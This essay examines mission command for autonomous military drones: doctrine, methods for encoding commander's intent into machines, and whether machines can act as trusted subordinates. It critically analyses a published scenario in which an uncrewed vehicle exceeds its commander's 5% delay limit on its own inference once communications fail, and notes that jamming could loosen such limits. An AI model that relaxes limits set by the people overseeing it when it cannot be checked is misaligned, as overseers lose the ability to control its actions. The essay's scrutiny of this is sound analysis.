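# Mission command for autonomous military systems and human-machine teams

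## What mission command is and why armies want machines to follow it

In mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. It is one approach to command and control, the exercise of authority over military forces. Command means setting aims and bearing responsibility, while control means directing and monitoring execution. NATO treats mission command as its general philosophy of command, and the US and British armies each have their own version. In the last few years, some military writers and serving generals have started to ask for machines, mostly drones, that could take the same kind of orders.

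### The doctrine

The American version comes from the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual with the number ADP 6-0. The Army there defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The reasoning is about knowledge. No single person in a battle knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of them, and the officer on the spot often understands the fight better than headquarters does. The Army lists seven principles:

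- Competence. Commanders keep assessing how capable their subordinates are, and delegate accordingly.
- Mutual trust, which grows out of shared experience. The Army sees "few shortcuts" to it.
- Shared understanding of the situation and the purpose. It starts with common doctrine and schooling, and it decays unless people keep talking.
- Commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state. Anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.
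- Mission-type orders (the manual has "mission orders"), which state the result and the reason for it but not the method.
- Disciplined initiative, meaning independent action by a subordinate that stays within the commander's intent.
- Risk acceptance. The Army separates this from gambling, which is risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

Writing the same task both ways shows the difference between a detailed order and a mission-type order. Suppose a brigade is withdrawing and a company has to protect it at a river. A detailed order might tell the company to leave at 0500 by the east road, put two platoons on the near bank at the marked positions, and fire on any vehicle that drives onto the bridge. A mission-type order might tell it to keep enemy armour from crossing the river before noon, so that the brigade can finish withdrawing along the south road. If the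 enemy ignores the bridge and starts to lay a pontoon a kilometre upstream, the detailed order doesn't cover it. Under the mission-type order, the company knows it should deal with the pontoon, because its task is to stop armour from crossing while the brigade withdraws.

The Army's historical example of mission command is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant sent to William T. Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and push as far as he could into enemy country. He promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see a plan. Sherman sent one six days later and restated Grant's purpose in his own words, saying that Johnston must stay too busy to send troops against the other Union armies.

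Disciplined initiative is probably the hardest of the seven principles for a subordinate. In the Army's account, subordinates follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, then act to achieve the intent and report when they can. This is "required, not just permitted". Before acting, they consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they try to contact the commander first. If they cannot get through, or would miss a fleeting opportunity by waiting, they must depart from their orders.

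Commanders still choose how tightly to control each phase of an operation. The landing phase of a helicopter assault, for instance, needs precise timing, while a pursuit leaves wide room for initiative. The choice also depends on trust, training and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity. Commanders can delegate authority, but they remain responsible for what subordinates do with it.

### The Prussian origin and the objection to it

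An American doctrine manual traces mission command to Prussia. According to the manual, Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 (which it dates to 1809) pushed Prussian reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst to look for a way to command large armies over wide battlefields. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, believed that no plan holds with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that commanders should issue only the most essential orders. He wrote that the advantage a commander hopes to gain by continual personal intervention "is largely illusory". The German army put his ideas into its regulations in 1888. The manual calls this approach *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics".

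*Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* (Fazekas, 2023) reports that the historians Robert Citino and Ricardo Herrera argue that the *Auftragstaktik* of American doctrine never existed. They say German documents of the period did not use the term and referred instead to the "independence of subordinate commanders". Fazekas traces the modern concept to the US Army's later study of how German commanders fought on the Eastern Front in the Second World War. The English term entered British doctrine in 1995 and US Army doctrine in 2003. Because mission command is a fairly recent concept with Prussian roots, Moltke's victories are weak evidence for how well it works now.

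### Why apply it to drones

Most of the small drones in the war in Ukraine are flown by a person who watches a video feed and steers by radio. Both sides jam these links. A drone that loses its link may hover, land or continue along a preset path, but its operator can no longer see whether the target has moved. Daniels argues in *AI and autonomy in contested operations* that the US military should presume connectivity will be poor or absent in most of its future operations. Headquarters are also vulnerable, since large ones make large targets. In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024), a US Army general calls Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts" for this reason. Human subordinates who lose contact are already expected to act within their commander's intent, and applying mission command to drones is attractive because it might give them a similar rule.

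The other reason is to save manpower. In October 2025, at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division said that a drone ambush takes four soldiers: one flies the drone, one stands guard, one carries the equipment and one sets up the antennas. He called this "the wrong math", according to Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand 'commander's intent'* (2025). He said AI autonomy would become useful "when we can fly drones by command, not by pilot", meaning when drones can understand commander's intent. Only one of the four soldiers flies the drone, so removing the pilot would still leave work for the other three. The large saving would come if one soldier could give orders to many drones.

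Major General Clair Gill, the Army's top aviator, said on the same panel that drone operators no longer need to be "hands on the sticks all the time". Soldiers can use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to tell a drone what to do, Gill said, and the algorithms then carry out the instructions "in a very disciplined fashion".

The two generals were describing different machines. Gill's drone follows instructions faithfully, so it may only be a convenient way to issue a detailed order. McIntosh's drone would have to understand the purpose of its instructions and, if the Army's own definition of disciplined initiative applies, recognise when they no longer serve it. He wanted such a drone but had none to show. His soldiers had built a $740 drone to train on in place of $2,500 commercial models, and they still needed software that could fly it and help decide where to drop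 grenades.

The Pentagon has since made plans for drones on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In December the command was still being planned. The officials in charge of building it plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, although the officials wrote that without new legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The mission statement quoted by Vincent is about building cheap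 unmanned systems quickly and in quantity and does not mention commander's intent, but a larger fleet makes it harder to find a pilot for every drone.

### Subordinate or staff aid

Writers on AI and mission command often fail to distinguish between two jobs a machine might do. It might be a subordinate that receives and carries out orders, or an aid that sorts information and suggests options to human commanders and their staffs, who then give orders to other people.

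Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, treat AI first as a staff aid and then as a subordinate. They open with a fictional infantry company in 2028, whose leaders get recommendations from algorithms about where to engage the enemy. Later they suggest that a soldier could express the commander's intent directly to an autonomous swarm, as long as the algorithm and the soldier had a common set of reference points. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) treated AI as a subordinate in 2021, when it wrote that the military would, in the near term, use mission command to manage the delegation of complex tasks to AI systems. Cody Nichols did the same in War on the Rocks in August 2026, describing the dozens of AI agents he commands as a hobby, without the dangers of combat. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware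 before scalpers do, and they pursue it within his intent even when he is unreachable. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, treats AI as a staff aid and asks whether AI-enabled command systems fit their surroundings well enough to support sound human judgement.

Most of the argument about the staff aid is over centralisation. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) fear that better information could end mission command. They argue that once networked sensors let senior commanders watch their units in near real time, a commander can go from guiding a team like a coach to moving pieces like a chess player. They expect automation to speed up observation and action while moving decisions further up the hierarchy.

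Simonetti and Tripodi compare the German 7th Panzer Division in France in 1940 with the US 1st Marine Division in Iraq in 2003. The German division was free to make its own decisions at a time when its superiors had no technology for controlling it in detail. The entire US chain of command could watch the Marines advance from afar, and their commander had autonomy only because higher headquarters chose to allow it. The comparison shows that the means to micromanage exist, but does little to show that senior officers used them. In fact, the US Army cites the 3rd Infantry Division's march to Baghdad, during the same invasion, as an example of mission command working well. Simonetti and Tripodi have a stronger example in Afghanistan, where the theatre commander often held the authority to approve targets for squad and platoon operations.

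Burdette and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They advise the US military to look for ways to use AI in concepts that draw on mission command, mass, deception and cyber resilience. According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they reason that command is limited by information rather than brainpower. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. AI makes both more capable without removing that gap in knowledge, so Burdette and colleagues expect neither a single machine general nor swarms that decide everything for themselves.

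Burdette and colleagues also doubt that any headquarters will see the whole battlefield. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method can guarantee a solution to every large case in a usable time. An enemy can exploit this with decoys and fake radio traffic. NP-hardness concerns worst cases, so it proves little by itself about a typical battle, and the decoys are probably a stronger reason for doubt. The assessment rests on a conceptual framework, and Burdette and colleagues call it preliminary.

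The two positions are compatible. Burdette and colleagues ask which arrangement would fight better, while Simonetti and Tripodi ask what leaders will be tempted to do, and a general could be tempted to micromanage even if doing so led to defeat.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*, try to solve the problem through system design. They want abundant data to flow up from the field and short, selected guidance to flow down. AI would condense raw feeds into structured databases, then turn those into recommendations. A battalion commander who might have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges would instead get one message identifying the blocked supply route and an alternative. They cite research on information overload, according to which more information improves decisions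 up to a point and then makes them worse.

Matei and Reed concede that the same visibility can tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. They mostly answer that careful integration will prevent this. Their figures measure only speed. In a student simulation at the US Military Academy, AI decision aids cut the time from sensor to shooter from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. Their scheme also fits awkwardly with the doctrine they build on. It gives headquarters the full depth of the battle, while tactical teams get what the software selects for them. The Army wants information to reach the lowest possible level so that subordinates can make informed decisions. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald's proposal for the US Air Force is closer to that aim. In a 2025 thesis, which Air University's *Mission Command* summarises, McDonald argues that AI can support independent decisions by giving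 subordinate commanders a common picture in real time.

Some hope that habit will keep Western armies from centralising command, but the habit may be weaker than their doctrine suggests. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the democratic West might have an edge over China in resisting centralisation, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* makes a similar case from the West's tradition of decentralised decisions. However, General Stephen Townsend said before the 2019 revision of the manual that many in the US Army found mission command "confusing or insincere", in remarks that Joint Base Langley-Eustis published.

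In all of these disputes, a person still receives and interprets the order, with better or worse information. When the subordinate is a machine, somebody has to put the commander's intent into a form it can use, and somebody has to answer for the result under policies such as Directive 3000.09, the US rules on autonomy in weapon systems. The discussion below is about machine subordinates.

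## How a commander's intent is put into a form a machine can use

An order has a task and a purpose, and the task is much easier to turn into software. Suppose the company at the river is holding off enemy armour until noon, and the brigade it is protecting gets away two hours early. A company commander who knows the purpose can see that the company has nothing left to protect and ask to pull out. A machine given only the task will guard the river until noon. To do anything else, it would need a record of why the river mattered and a way to detect that the reason no longer applied.

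Some sample orders for machines include a purpose. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, for example, describes a surveillance task with an "in order to" clause. But if the software can't act on that clause, the clause informs only the people who read the order.

### Preloaded key tasks

The simplest method is to load a list of tasks onto a drone before launch and have it turn to the list when it loses contact. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, proposed this in a July 2025 article for the Modern War Institute. He starts with the key tasks in the commander's intent because they are discrete, well defined and easiest to translate into machine inputs. He would also load some of the commander's critical information requirements, which are facts the commander has asked for, such as where particular enemy systems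 are.

Corbett illustrates the idea with a fictional reconnaissance mission. A ground force has to find and destroy certain enemy systems. Its planners have ranked the systems by importance and marked the areas where they expect to find them. The unit launches small drones that carry cameras and possibly weapons. Jamming soon cuts the drones off from their operators, and they revert to the key tasks. They fly to the marked areas in order and scan for anything on the target list. When a drone finds a match, it works out the target's grid coordinates, then flies back towards where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until the link returns. It then transmits the coordinates so that artillery can fire on the target, and the operator sends it out again with the same or a revised intent.

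Corbett calls this a version of commander's intent, but it is closer to a contingency plan. The ground force presumably wants those systems destroyed for a reason, perhaps to open a road for an advance, but the drone has no representation of that reason. If the force calls off the advance while the drone is out of contact, the drone keeps searching. If it passes over a column of bridging equipment that isn't on its list, it flies on, even if the column matters more than any target on the list. The scenario also doesn't specify whether a drone that finds a low-priority target in the first area should turn back to report it or keep looking for a better one, a choice a human scout would make by considering what the force was trying to do.

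Corbett says the drone should receive the end state along with the key tasks, "in the form of discrete instructions". This probably doesn't help much, because an end state in that form is one more instruction, and the drone in his scenario never uses an end state to choose between tasks.

A contingency plan can still be worth having, because it would let Corbett's drone continue useful work after losing its link and bring back the result. People can also read a list of tasks before launch and predict fairly well what the drone will do. Corbett sees this as a safeguard. He argues that specific, closed-ended tasks keep humans in the chain of decisions that leads to a strike, and in his scenario the drone only locates the target.

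The only support for all this is a thought experiment. Corbett says that the necessary technologies exist separately, but that no single military unmanned system combines them. He also notes that researchers have done little work on extracting tasks from written intent in a military setting.

### Translating ordinary language into goals and constraints

Commanders would rather explain their intent in their own words than fill in a task list. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that turns a paragraph of ordinary English into goals and constraints. A goal is a state the machine should try to bring about, and a constraint is a condition it must not break. Goals and constraints leave the machine freer than a task list does, because it can take any action that serves the goals and stays within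 the constraints.

The researchers used the board game Risk, in which players place troops on territories and fight for control of a map. Their version had 21 territories in five continents named after colours. Each participant saw where two opponents had placed their troops and then placed 14 of their own. The participant then scored six goals, such as "keep our troops close together" and "maximize battles throughout the game", from -100 (pursuing the goal would wreck the strategy) to 100 (the goal was essential). Participants also set three to eight constraints by filling in templates such as "I must have troops on (continent)", which allowed 190 possible constraints. Finally, they described the strategy in plain words. The researchers collected 1,053 examples from 230 people and used most of them to train a small language model with 125 million parameters.

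One example in the paper shows how the translation works. A player puts all 14 troops on the Purple continent, with seven in one territory, five in another and two in a third. The player explains that the aim is to protect Purple and that seven troops on that one territory should make it unbeatable there. The player isn't keen on battles, wants to beat the black player first, and will avoid Red "for now", because it looks like the hardest continent to control. Tambwekar and colleagues give three constraints as an appropriate translation:

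- The player must have troops on Purple.
- The player must not have troops on Red.
- The player must place at least seven troops to defend a country effectively.

The first constraint is a fair reading. The second turns a temporary choice, made for a stated reason, into an unconditional ban. If the opponents left Red nearly empty, a human deputy who had heard the explanation would reconsider, but a machine bound by the constraint would stay out. The third turns a remark about one territory into a rule for any country, and the player's own placement breaks that rule, since the other two territories hold five troops and two. The goal scores would presumably reflect the dislike of battles. They include a goal for fighting opponents one at a time, but there is no way to record that black comes first.

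Tambwekar and colleagues tested the model on 30 examples they had held back, and compared its answers with those of 114 people recruited online and of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. Each person did a tutorial and then interpreted three strategies. ChatGPT got a prompt of about 1,000 words with one worked example. The table gives the average number of correct answers per strategy.

| Interpreter | Goals correct (of 6) | Constraints correct (of 8) |
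|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| Human participants | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model beat both by statistically significant margins, but it still got fewer than half the goals right. The model sorted each goal score into one of five equal bands, so random guessing would average 1.2 out of six. The constraint scores may overstate the model's accuracy. Participants gave 5.62 constraints on average, which leaves more than two of the eight slots empty, and in the paper's description of training, a correctly empty slot counts as a correct prediction.

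The human score is also a weak benchmark because it came from members of the public with a short tutorial, not staff officers who had worked with the person giving the order. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that participants used the goal scale differently, so one person might give 60 where another would give 90. A model trained on a thousand examples can learn how people usually use the scale, which a person can't do from one example. The participants had also chosen their goals and constraints before writing their descriptions, which probably pushed them towards the wording of the templates and made the descriptions easier to interpret than real orders would be.

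Risk also lacks much of what makes intent hard to convey in war. Every player can see the whole board, the rules don't change, nobody can plant decoys, and there are no civilians. The designers could list every permitted constraint in advance. Most importantly, all players want to win, so nobody has to explain why they are fighting, and the six "goals" are really styles of play. A military commander has to convey a purpose that changes with each operation. The experiment also covered only translation. The researchers built a Risk simulator in which an agent could learn to act on the output, but left that training, and any way of revising a strategy during play, to later work. So there is no evidence of what such an agent would do when its plan failed.

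### Newer language models and restricted vocabularies

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) makes the much bolder claim that agents built on large language models can combine a transcript of a commander's spoken intent with drone observations and intelligence reports, without anyone first putting the material into a fixed format. These agents can also set their own sub-goals and reorder them as the situation changes. If that holds up in combat, a machine would no longer need a menu of 190 constraints. But the claim rests on the models' general abilities, and a test on military intent would have to show that they choose the sub-goals the commander would have wanted.

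The closest published tests come from civilian work. *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system turned spoken-style commands into coordinated drone flights with a 94% success rate, about as good as expert manual control. Language models applied directly to the same job succeeded 11% of the time, which suggests that the software around the model matters a great deal. However, a disaster area has no opponent trying to mislead the drones, and the purpose of finding survivors needs little explanation.

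Some designers constrain the language model more tightly. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, the mission's goals and rules are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always be true or the order in which things must happen. The language model proposes sequences of subtasks that satisfy the formulas, and the operator only needs to give occasional confirmation or guidance. If the plan fails, the system can look for another sequence that obeys the rules. This is more flexible than a preloaded list, but someone still has to write the formulas.

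In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a paper on spacecraft rendezvous, a language model fills in a mission form from the operator's command. To avoid inventing details, it leaves blank anything the command does not support. This would also be sensible for military orders, since a blank can prompt a question. The researchers wrote each correct form first and used templates to generate the test command from it, so they could score the answers exactly. Every test command therefore had one right reading, which a commander's statement of intent often lacks.

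In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, and its partners offered up to $100 million in awards through a competition to develop an "orchestrator". This software would turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said the software should accept plain language about "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

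The sample commands are more modest. One in the guidance for industry, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), is for five craft to take up a formation. Another is for a vehicle to hold its position, save its battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The second command allows for one foreseen change, much as Corbett's list does, but it doesn't include the reason the line matters. OpenAI's planned role in the competition is narrower still, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Its technology would translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. In November the department announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation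 looked at whether operators could task, manage and understand different kinds of vehicle through the same software.

Another way to avoid misreadings is to limit what the commander can say. Abbass and colleagues (2022), in *JSwarm*, designed a command language modelled on Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language with only three main verbs (do, go and come). Their example is an artificial sheepdog herding a flock. Every movement in the example is an attraction, a repulsion or a pause, so a phrase like "come to collection point" corresponds directly to a force in the dog's steering equations. They argue that a machine reasoning in simple logical propositions would misinterpret many sentences of unrestricted English. Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass (2022), in *Onto4MAT*, addressed the related problem of shared meaning with an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them,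 which people and machines in a team can both use.

These vocabularies make commands precise, but the phrases in the herding example specify where to move, not why the farmer wants the flock moved. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call JSwarm an initial bridge between the wording of doctrine and the representations a computer needs. They also warn that "machine understanding" in this sense does not imply human reasoning or a grasp of nuance.

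McDermott and Folds (2022) propose a language called RECITAL in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*. It combines rules of engagement, commander's intent and transfers of authority, and it divides intent into purpose, key actions, end state and "expressives", which carry any further shades of meaning. This keeps the purpose from being lost when someone enters the order, but getting a machine to reason from it is a separate problem. In 2022, McDermott and Folds did not expect machines to handle unspoken contingencies as well as trained people in the near term.

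### Intent as a weight on every choice

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University want a commander's intent to shape everything a system does, including the choices it makes long before anyone fires. They describe their scheme, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), most fully in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion article that Breaking Defense published in May. The commander supplies objectives, priorities, limits and an acceptable level of risk. The machine receives these as constraints and numerical weights, which stay in force throughout the operation.

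They describe the scheme in signal-processing terms, using three functions of frequency, f. Frequency here means how often and how quickly something changes.

- A(f) is the system's own behaviour, sorted by frequency. Commander's intent and policy limits change slowly and sit at the low end. Reactions to local events sit at the high end.
- W(f) is the weighting. It works roughly like the equaliser on a stereo, turning some kinds of behaviour up and others down according to the mission, the risk and the conditions.
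- S(f) is what comes out when W(f) is applied to A(f), meaning the decisions and actions the system actually takes.

For drones escorting a supply convoy, staying with the convoy is a slow, lasting aim, while dodging fire and chasing attackers are fast reactions. A suitable W(f) would leave dodging unchanged and reduce chasing as the drones got further from the trucks. If a landslide blocked the road, the same weights would apply to the choice of a detour. The main advantage over a fallback list is that nobody would need to have written an instruction for landslides.

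However, a weight records how much something matters, not why. Suppose an infantry platoon joins the convoy and takes over its protection. The drones could now be more useful scouting ahead, but the weight on staying close remains the same until a person or a programmed rule changes it. Annett and Giordano want the weights to respond to context, which would help only if the designers had anticipated this kind of context.

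The mathematics is also unfinished. Annett and Giordano do not explain how an engineer would sort a drone's decisions by frequency or arrive at the numbers in W(f), although they say they are developing a version based on fuzzy logic, which allows degrees between true and false. The main text defines S(f) as the system's resulting behaviour, but the diagram's caption defines it as "supervisory constraints", which would make it something people impose on the system. How fast something changes is also a doubtful guide to how it should be governed, because a decision to fire may take a second yet should depend heavily on the slowest-changing rules.

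Annett and Giordano would build the commander's preferences in from the start. They argue that the usual safeguard, in which a person approves each strike, comes too late because by then the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets. Suppose it has moved every armed drone north overnight, and in the morning an officer must decide whether to approve an attack on a column of trucks. The officer can refuse, but if they would rather hit a bridge in the south, no drone is close enough. Requiring approval at every earlier step would solve this, but the system would lose the speed that made it attractive.

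A veto at the end can't restore options that earlier choices have closed off, but it can still be useful. An officer who notices that the targeted trucks are full of refugees can stop the attack, while preference weights set the evening before might not. Building in the commander's preferences also means that the commander makes more of the decisions early, when there is less information.

Annett and Giordano have relied more on late approval in other papers. Their *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) also presented SYNTHComm, but said that choosing and engaging targets would require immediate human evaluation and approval. *Losing the Loop* (2026), published a month before the Breaking Defense article, included mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past set thresholds. That article describes control as a property of the system's design instead of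 a series of separate human interventions. Weights could guide the system between checkpoints, but the article doesn't say which checkpoints would remain. In September 2026, *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts*, by Murray, Annett and Giordano, applied SYNTHComm to the Army's planning process, where AI assists the staff.

SYNTHComm is so far a proposal, and neither the 2025 essay nor the two from spring 2026 reports a test of it. According to the 2025 essay, AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent". The scheme could still work if people interpreted the intent beforehand and gave the machine only the resulting weights. But the machine's performance would then depend on how well those people had foreseen the situations it might meet, and commanders adopted mission command because they could not foresee enough of them.

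## Whether a machine can act as a trusted subordinate

Even if a machine can represent some version of the commander's intent, the commander still has to decide how far to rely on the machine when it is out of contact. The principles of mission command help commanders make that decision about human subordinates. Two assessments, published six years apart, consider which of those principles a machine could meet.

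### The principles one by one

Robert Bunker, a security scholar attached to the US Army War College, made the first assessment of whether a machine can act as a trusted subordinate in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). He starts from the premise that "mission command is solely focused on humans waging war", a line quoted by the paper's publisher, the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues revised his conclusions in their paper on meaningful human command, the idea that a person sets the intent and limits and the machine acts within them.

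| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Left out |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes ("functional confidence") |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission-type orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes ("functionally bounded") |

Bunker says without qualification that a machine can satisfy two principles of mission command, competence and risk acceptance, which he thinks it can reduce to calculation. According to Viher's (2020) review of the paper in the Croatian journal *Strategos*, Bunker takes competence to mean acting successfully or efficiently, and thinks a machine can accept risk by computing the possible outcomes. But accepting a risk also requires judging whether it is worth taking. Software might put the chance of losing a supply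 truck at 10%, and whether the supplies are worth that risk depends on what the commander needs them for. Hepworth and colleagues also say a machine can accept risk, although in their scenario the vehicle estimates the risks and the commander chooses which to take. They leave out competence because they compare only the principles that Western armies list most often.

Neither Bunker nor Hepworth and colleagues think a commander and a machine can trust each other. Bunker regards trust as an emotion that people build up through shared experience. Hepworth and colleagues agree, but think a commander can manage with functional confidence, which means relying on a machine for particular tasks within set bounds. The machine doesn't trust the commander in return, but this may matter less than it would with a human subordinate, who needs that trust partly because being blamed for using initiative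 could damage their career.

On shared understanding, Bunker thinks a machine can follow the logic of a situation but not its moral side. Hepworth and colleagues revise this answer to yes because a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints. But they later complain that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, with questionnaires, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", so it is hard to see how anyone could check their answer.

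Bunker doubts that machines can handle intent, orders and initiative, because the games at which computers had beaten people by 2020, such as chess, go and poker, have fixed rules. He expected machines' decisions to become much worse than human ones as a battlefield grew more complex. In Viher's example, a fast autonomous system can win an engagement but kill civilians, so that its side loses support and the enemy gains recruits. Hepworth and colleagues answer that intent gives a machine objectives to optimise for and constraints to work within, that mission-type orders suit machines because they leave the method open, and that a machine can work out actions nobody programmed for the specific case.

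They are right that Bunker's view of the technology is outdated. He wrote before large language models were in wide use, and AI can now handle many tasks that nobody has defined mathematically. But they base most of their upgrades on a fictional scenario they wrote themselves, in which the machine does what the principles require. The scenario can illustrate what it would mean for a machine to meet the principles, but it can't show that a real one would.

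Bunker also assessed machines against a second list, seven qualities of mission command that all begin with C. He thought machines could have competence and communication, but not character, courage, commitment, compassion or the seventh quality, which again amounts to trust. Some of these matter less for a machine. Courage, for instance, helps people act despite fear, which a drone doesn't feel. Compassion is harder to dismiss, because it can stop a soldier from carrying out an order that has become cruel.

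### A casualty evacuation

In the scenario by Hepworth and colleagues, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground in view of the enemy. The second runs off-road under trees, where debris often blocks the path. The third is well hidden, but so steep and narrow that the vehicle might run out of energy.

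The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, it must report at once. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation".

The track is dry, and the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports this to the commander. Then it reaches a fallen tree that it can't get past. The way round would add 7%, so it sends a message describing the detour, the extra risk of a breakdown and the casualty's stable condition. The message doesn't get through, so the vehicle sends another reporting that it is in a dead zone and going ahead, and takes the detour. The vehicle is partway round when the commander gets the notification and approves.

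Hepworth and colleagues count the detour as disciplined initiative. Nobody had programmed the vehicle for this obstacle, and it derived the detour from the commander's intent, which was to save the soldier's life, stay under cover and avoid delay. They compare its behaviour to what a commander would expect from a human team.

US Army doctrine gives them some support because it expects subordinates to try to reach the commander before departing from their orders. The vehicle tried to make contact, and it had good reason not to stay behind a tree when a casualty needed surgery. The order's literal wording also supports them, since it requires a notification and a recommendation but doesn't require the vehicle to wait for an answer. On that reading, the vehicle did nearly everything the order required and fell short because the radio failed.

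However, Hepworth and colleagues call the 5% an "allowable limit" and the detour "originally unapproved", and the commander in their example notes that the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold. If 5% was a limit, the vehicle broke it based on its own inference about what the commander would want. The commander set the figure knowing that debris often blocked the route, so it is hard to argue that a fallen tree was unexpected enough to justify exceeding the limit.

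According to Hepworth and colleagues, the loss of communications, rather than the tree, changed the context and required the vehicle to use more freedom and relax its constraints. An enemy could exploit such a rule by jamming the radio to loosen the machine's limits. The rule also makes "functionally bounded" initiative hard to define if the bounds loosen when nobody can check. Human subordinates also gain freedom when the radio fails, but a good one would have some idea why the commander said 5% and not 10%. The scenario includes no reason for the figure.

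Suppose the commander had chosen 5% because friendly artillery was about to shell the ground beyond the trees, and a vehicle running any later would drive into the shelling. The vehicle's inference would then have been wrong, and its detour might have killed the casualty. To cover that case, the story would have to show whether the vehicle could have found out, perhaps by going back to where the radio last worked and asking, much as the drone in Corbett's scenario flies back to recover its link. It would also have to show what the commander could still do when the message arrived late, and how anyone would trace the bad inference afterwards and stop other vehicles from repeating it. In the published version, the commander approves a detour that is already going well. The approval shows that the commander was content with the result, but the commander would have been just as content if the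 vehicle had guessed.

Telling the story in two versions would help to separate the two readings. The tree and the radio silence are the same in both, but in the first the commander has explained that 5% is a rough figure, and in the second that shells will start to fall at a certain time. A subordinate with disciplined initiative would go round the tree in the first version, and would wait, turn back or look for another way in the second. A vehicle that only relaxes its limits when it loses contact would take the detour in both.

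### Who controls the interpretation

The commander in the scenario may not have known how much delay was acceptable until the vehicle met the tree. Payne (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, sees this as a general problem with handing tactical decisions to AI. Commanders often discover what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold. They can give a machine goals and rules of engagement beforehand, but these may not cover every possibility. He imagines an AI that must choose during a fight between letting a friendly soldier die and killing two people who are probably civilians, outcomes that few commanders would have ranked in advance.

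Payne is a little sceptical of the fear that technology will lead senior commanders to micromanage, since a commander has too little attention to do much of it. He expects AI to cause the opposite problem, because when a machine decides faster than headquarters can follow, the commander no longer controls how intent is interpreted. Having the machine ask a person for guidance before it acts would help, and he thinks this is sometimes worth doing even if it means losing a robot. But he considers it a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines don't pause.

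He made this argument in 2015 without experimental evidence, and it relies heavily on speed. But the evacuation vehicle is only as fast as a slow truck, and its commander lost control of it because the radio failed. So the same problem can arise with a slow machine whenever it has to act before new guidance can reach it.

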